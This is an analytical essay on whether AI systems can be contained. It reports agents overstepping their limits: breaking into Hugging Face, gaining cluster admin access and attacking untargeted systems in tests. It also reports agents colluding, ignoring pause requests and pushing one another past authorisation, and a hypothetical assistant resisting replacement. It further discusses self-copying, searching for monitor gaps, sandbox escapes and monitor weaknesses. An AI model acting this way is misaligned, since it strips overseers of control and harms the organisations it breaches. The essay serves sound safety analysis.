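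After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. An alarm that day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. According to the technical report, the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The incident is therefore better evidence of what the agents could do without those safeguards than of what a customer's assistant can do.

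It also shows a limit of time horizons, which describe one agent working alone. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents tested risky ideas while others waited for the results or kept the shared tools working. But the agents also duplicated work, ignored one another's requests to pause and sometimes undid one another's changes, so the group of 1,200 was not 1,200 times as capable as one agent.

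### Other break-ins

Other developers have had this problem too. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. METR says that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards, and cites a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour in the Institute's own security tests.

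The Institute also tests models on simulated networks, where a break-in harms nobody. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a test of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its security filters off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by compromising software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The simulation measured ability and inclination together, so Astra's higher rate could come from more skill, more willingness to overstep, or both.

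### Copies and successors

A system that wanted to escape its developer would need to copy itself. The Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides self-copying into skills such as obtaining a model's files, renting a computer and keeping a copy running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 groups. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

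Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind the models of late 2026, so its failures are a poor guide to what those models can do. But success rates on individual steps overstate the chance of completing the whole task. If copying took four steps and a system had an 80% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), even if no one was trying to stop it.

The July agents found an easier way to keep a project going than copying a network. OpenAI kept launching new agents from the same model, and each one could read what earlier agents had written. The agent that started the main message board had a limited budget. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the first agent gave it a file of notes on what the group had learned. The second agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

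Bengio's point about copies therefore applies to any successor that will pursue the same goal, including one that people start for their own reasons. To end such a project, people may have to find and delete the notes as well as stop the agents. OpenAI had cleared an earlier board when it rebuilt the software service on 6 July, but agents started a new board within two days.

### Persuading people

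The office assistant's first resource was Ruth, whom it could try to talk into a delay. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results make the assistant's 2% chance per day of persuading Ruth seem more plausible, although getting someone to donate is very different from getting them to break their employer's rules.

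The agents at OpenAI mostly had to persuade one another. When one was reluctant to give up its run for an experiment, another reminded it of its promise and argued that the results would save hundreds of others. OpenAI also describes an agent that paused because it recognised that an action on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

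A system that can recruit other AI agents has less need to win over people. Earlier, each person the assistant contacted had a 5% chance of reporting it. If the July agents are typical, other agents are much less likely to report it, since almost none of those July agents thought of telling a human.

### What still depends on people

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but it suspects that some outside process ended their runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. The attack soon wound down, though nobody seems to have intended that. Most of its leaders had stopped a day before Hugging Face locked the rest out.

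The agents could not prevent this because they were running on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense. If each of 1,200 agents had needed a rented computer at £2 an hour, the price in the office assistant's escape plan, the group would have owed £57,600 a day. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days, mostly to have AI agents read and analyse the records.

A system could steal computing time instead, but it would have access only until somebody noticed and was able to cut it off. The agents took over a workspace that a Modal customer was paying for, and they lost it after Hugging Face told Modal about the attack.

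A program also faces legal obstacles to using money, because it cannot own a server or sign a lease in its own name. It needs a person or company to do so, or a false identity that passes checks. It might deceive a supplier, as the office assistant could when it cancelled the order in Ruth's name, but the supplier could stop providing the service once it discovered the fraud.

People still run and repair the power stations and chip factories that AI needs. METR's time horizons are weak evidence of whether AI could take over this work, because METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and computer security. An agent could hire someone for a physical job, as GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle, but it would then depend on that person. None of the systems described here comes close to meeting RAND's requirement that an AI keep running without human support.

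AI development depends less on human labour than it did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic, published in November 2026. Since October 2025, scores for the company's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though these were informal self-reports. Human researchers still controlled the work and mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw some signs that models working fully autonomously would soon contribute more.

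Faster research could remove some kinds of dependence on people sooner than others. A model that improved its successor's code might need fewer programmers within months, but it would still need people to build a power station. In July, the agents reached another company's servers without human help, but they could not have replaced a failed power supply in one of them.

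## Does withholding the means make a conflicting desire harmless?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face started with no internet access but soon gained extensive access. OpenAI could respond by building stronger barriers around them. A more radical idea is to build machines that only answer questions and leave all action to people.

### Google Maps doesn't drive

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case in 2012 for such machines, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ask for another if she dislikes the motorway. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the route itself. Karnofsky thought that people who feared powerful AI had mostly pictured agents and neglected the possibility of a very powerful tool.

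AI researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. This restriction does not make an oracle with goals safe, since the office assistant could lobby Ruth for its job with words alone. An oracle with no preference about what happens next would have no such reason to mislead its users. The case for oracles therefore depends more on their lack of goals than on whether they have passwords.

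### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build an oracle without goals. Bengio and colleagues divided it into two parts in their 2025 proposal. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine works out what those theories imply about a question. Each theory gets a weight:

weight = 2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

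Here L is the theory's length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight. P(data | theory) measures how well the theory fits the evidence. The machine's answer is the weighted average of the theories' answers.

Suppose a water company asks whether raising the pressure will burst a pipe. One theory is that frost caused past bursts. It is 10 bits long, gives the past data a probability of 0.2 and puts the risk at 1%. Another is that pressure caused them. It is 12 bits long, gives the data a probability of 0.8 and puts the risk at 31%. (Real theories would be much longer.) The extra two bits divide the pressure theory's weight by four, but it fits the data four times as well, so the theories get equal weight and the answer is the average of their risks, 16%. A system that had settled on the frost theory would have answered 1%, and the company might have raised the pressure and flooded a street.

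The world model resembles Hawkins's map in that people choose where to go. It can also be much simpler than the machinery that uses it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing Go well takes a large network. Bengio and colleagues hope a compact world model could generate many of the examples for training the inference machine, which would reduce the need for real data.

A system that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up people's wish to survive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling the training data to prevent this. If a clerk writes "I can't let them replace me", the data would record that the clerk wrote this. The predictor would then try to explain the sentence, perhaps by the clerk's fear of losing his job, without learning to produce similar sentences itself. It would separately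 estimate whether any claim in the text was true. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make a long plan harder to carry out.

The system is still at an early stage. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing power to train and evaluate the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). In September Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, which LawZero plans to spend on researchers, computers and an office in Berlin. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

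### A forecast that empties a bank

Even an honest answer can change what it describes. A sound bank could still fail if its customers panicked. A predictor could accurately announce a 2% chance of failure, because the customers would then stay calm, or a 99% chance, because they would then rush to withdraw their money.

Now suppose the developers train the predictor on how its published forecasts turn out. They count a failure as 1 and survival as 0, and penalise the squared difference between the forecast and the result. If the forecast p matches the true chance, the average penalty is

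p(1 − p)

which is 0.0196 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. The predictor would therefore learn to announce the collapse. Nobody gave it a goal about banks, but the training rewarded it for making the world more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues raised this danger, and their main answer is to rule out that kind of training. Their predictor would learn from a fixed set of past data, and the effects of its answers would never influence the current round of training. In the 2026 paper, they also bar developers from choosing between versions of the predictor by how well their forecasts turned out in use. If several forecasts would each come true if issued, separate code that people can inspect would choose between them by stated rules. In the bank's case, such a rule could favour the forecast that leaves the bank standing.

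These rules restrict LawZero as well as its AI. If LawZero released two versions and kept the one customers liked better, it would be selecting a predictor for its effects on people, much as developers do when they reward a chatbot for pleasing its users. LawZero is a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A company with shareholders would probably find the rules harder to follow.

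Another objection is that a reader might do what the answer recommends. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique posted online, gives the example of somebody who asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps that includes building an agent. Bengio's team would put a guardrail between the predictor and the reader to estimate the probability that an answer would cause harm and withhold the answer if the risk was too high. This could stop the cancer plan if the predictor correctly forecast what the agent would do. It would not stop somebody who had the predictor without the guardrail, and the 2026 paper's safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse.

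### Could a predictor acquire goals by accident?

The agents that hoarded keys learned to want them because keys had helped them earn rewards. A predictor trained only to explain old data would get no reward for steering events. But training produces a large network that nobody fully understands, and some networks that predict well might also have hidden goals. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance of getting one of these:

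chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The researchers sort all the predictors that a network could start out as by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is 100 million, the theorem allows a chance as high as one in ten.

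The safety argument therefore depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would take many wrong safety judgements that all supported the same plan. If a plan needed the predictor to miss 20 dangers, each with an independent 1% chance of being missed, the chance of missing them all would be one in 10⁴⁰. But a single hidden goal could cause all 20 mistakes, in which case the chances would not be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would make the predictor less accurate and that nothing in the training would favour it. If so, C should be small too.

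This is a good reason to expect fewer accidental goals than in a system trained to get results. It is harder to say how many fewer, because the theorem gives no values for C and R. The method for labelling the data is also still only a list of requirements. And the argument covers only harms that need a coordinated series of errors, so it doesn't cover an honest mistake about the water pipe.

### Why owners add tools

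In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents, even if tools were safer, because the people who build and buy AIs would want agents. An agent can act without waiting for a person to read its advice. It can also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing.

Having a person check an AI's recommendations can cost more than the errors it prevents. Suppose an AI adviser recommends whether to pay each insurance claim, and a clerk on £20 an hour spends five minutes checking each recommendation. Each check costs about £1.67. If the clerk catches one error in every 100 claims, and an error costs £50, a check saves only 50p on average. The insurer would make more money by letting the system pay claims itself, even though the clerk does catch errors.

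Rare disasters change the calculation, but only if the owner has to pay for them. If one claim in 1,000 would cause £10,000 of damage without a check, each check saves £10 on average and is well worth the money. If nine-tenths of the damage falls on other people, the owner saves only £1 per check and will be tempted to stop checking. A law that made owners pay for all the damage would restore the reason to keep the clerk.

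Bengio and colleagues expect competition between companies and countries to favour agents in this way, and they think only global coordination could stop it. They hope countries would find it easier to agree on limits if a safer kind of AI offered many of the same benefits.

The online critique also makes Gwern's point about learning, and adds that observation alone is not enough to establish what causes what. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to take vitamins. An agent could run an experiment to find out. A system that only reads can still learn from other people's experiments, since the results of a randomized trial of the vitamin are evidence about causes for anyone who reads them. Scientist AI could also suggest the next experiment for people to run. It would probably learn more slowly than an agent with its own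 laboratory, so the critique is more persuasive as an argument that predictors would struggle to compete with agents than as an argument about what predictors could ever know.

LawZero's plans show how strong the demand for agents is. LawZero is the best-funded attempt to build an AI that does not act, but its Scientist AI will at first make other companies' agents, such as Claude and Gemini, safer to use by checking their actions and blocking those that seem too dangerous. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, Bengio describes such predictors as monitors for untrusted agents.

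A monitored agent might still try thousands of plans until it found one that the monitor wrongly passed, much as a planner might search for gaps in LeCun's frozen cost module. Bengio and colleagues say the monitor must therefore be at least as capable as the agent it checks. The guarantees in their 2026 paper apply to the predictor, not to agents that people build around it.

### The same box with a stronger occupant

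Confinement can appear to work for years because the system inside is weak. Suppose a test environment has five unknown flaws, and a weak system has a 1% chance of finding each one. It has about a 5% chance of finding at least one way out. A stronger system with a 50% chance of finding each flaw would have a 97% chance. Months of safe operation with the weak system would therefore be little evidence that the same environment could contain the stronger one.

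Engineers could reply that they improve the box too, and that strong systems can help. They can ask friendly agents to look for flaws, then repair whatever the agents find before putting a new model inside. This should help a great deal, but it is limited to flaws the present agents can find, and it relies on them to report everything.

### Eleven days without tools

OpenAI's response to the break-in tested whether a leading company would withhold means it already had. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters where they could execute code. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer because, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it first wanted to study the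 models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the old system did not cover every training run or other job in which models used tools. The new system examines the network's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators.

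These measures did not prevent another incident. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained it, then paused training, evaluation and internal use with tools for its most capable models. It set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for the agents to escape and also avoid its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

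OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October. It had repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during training. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

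OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but there is no published figure for the cost of the September pause. The pause lasted eleven days, about 3% of a year, which a company in a close race would notice but could probably withstand. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that a developer will withhold tools for a short time after a public failure, but weak evidence that it would do so for years while its competitors carried on.

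OpenAI kept expanding the tools it supplies to customers. On 29 September, during the pause, it added computer use to the service that other businesses use to build agents, which let those agents carry out tasks in a web browser (OpenAI, 2026). This may well be consistent with the pause, which concerned the company's most capable models in its own research. But a browser can provide many means at once. An agent can send email if the browser is signed in to a webmail account, and it may be able to spend money if the browser is signed in to a shop. OpenAI leaves sign-in and the approval of websites to each customer's application, so businesses that want their agents to finish the job now make some of the decisions about what to withhold.

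### Safety or time?

A limit on means can provide lasting safety if the system can't use its remaining means to remove the limit and the people in charge have little reason to lift it. Suppose the bank refuses to let Ruth's office assistant pay out more than £500 a day. Whatever the assistant wants and however well it plans, the company can lose at most £500 a day through those payments, as long as the assistant can't change the bank's rule or talk Ruth into changing it. Bengio and colleagues similarly think that people might safely run an agent with narrow abilities and few possible actions, such as one that drives a car.

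A ban on internet access is harder to maintain for a general agent that writes and runs software, because any program it can reach may contain a way around the ban. The July agents used their permission to install software to get almost everything else they obtained. Such a limit lasts until a model becomes skilled enough to defeat it or somebody lifts it to save money. METR estimated in January that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 131 days. At that rate, a barrier that fails once models can handle tasks eight times as long as they can now will last about 13 months.

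The value of those months depends on how people use them. They could repair the barrier, which might gain them a few more months, or they could find out what the confined system wants, for example by running the long, dull office test on copies trained with different rewards, and then change the training. OpenAI's August measures included some such work, since the company said it wanted more evidence of alignment before its largest run. The steps it reported before restarting in October mainly concerned security and monitoring. They may have made the next escape harder, but they would not have removed a desire that gave a model a reason to try.
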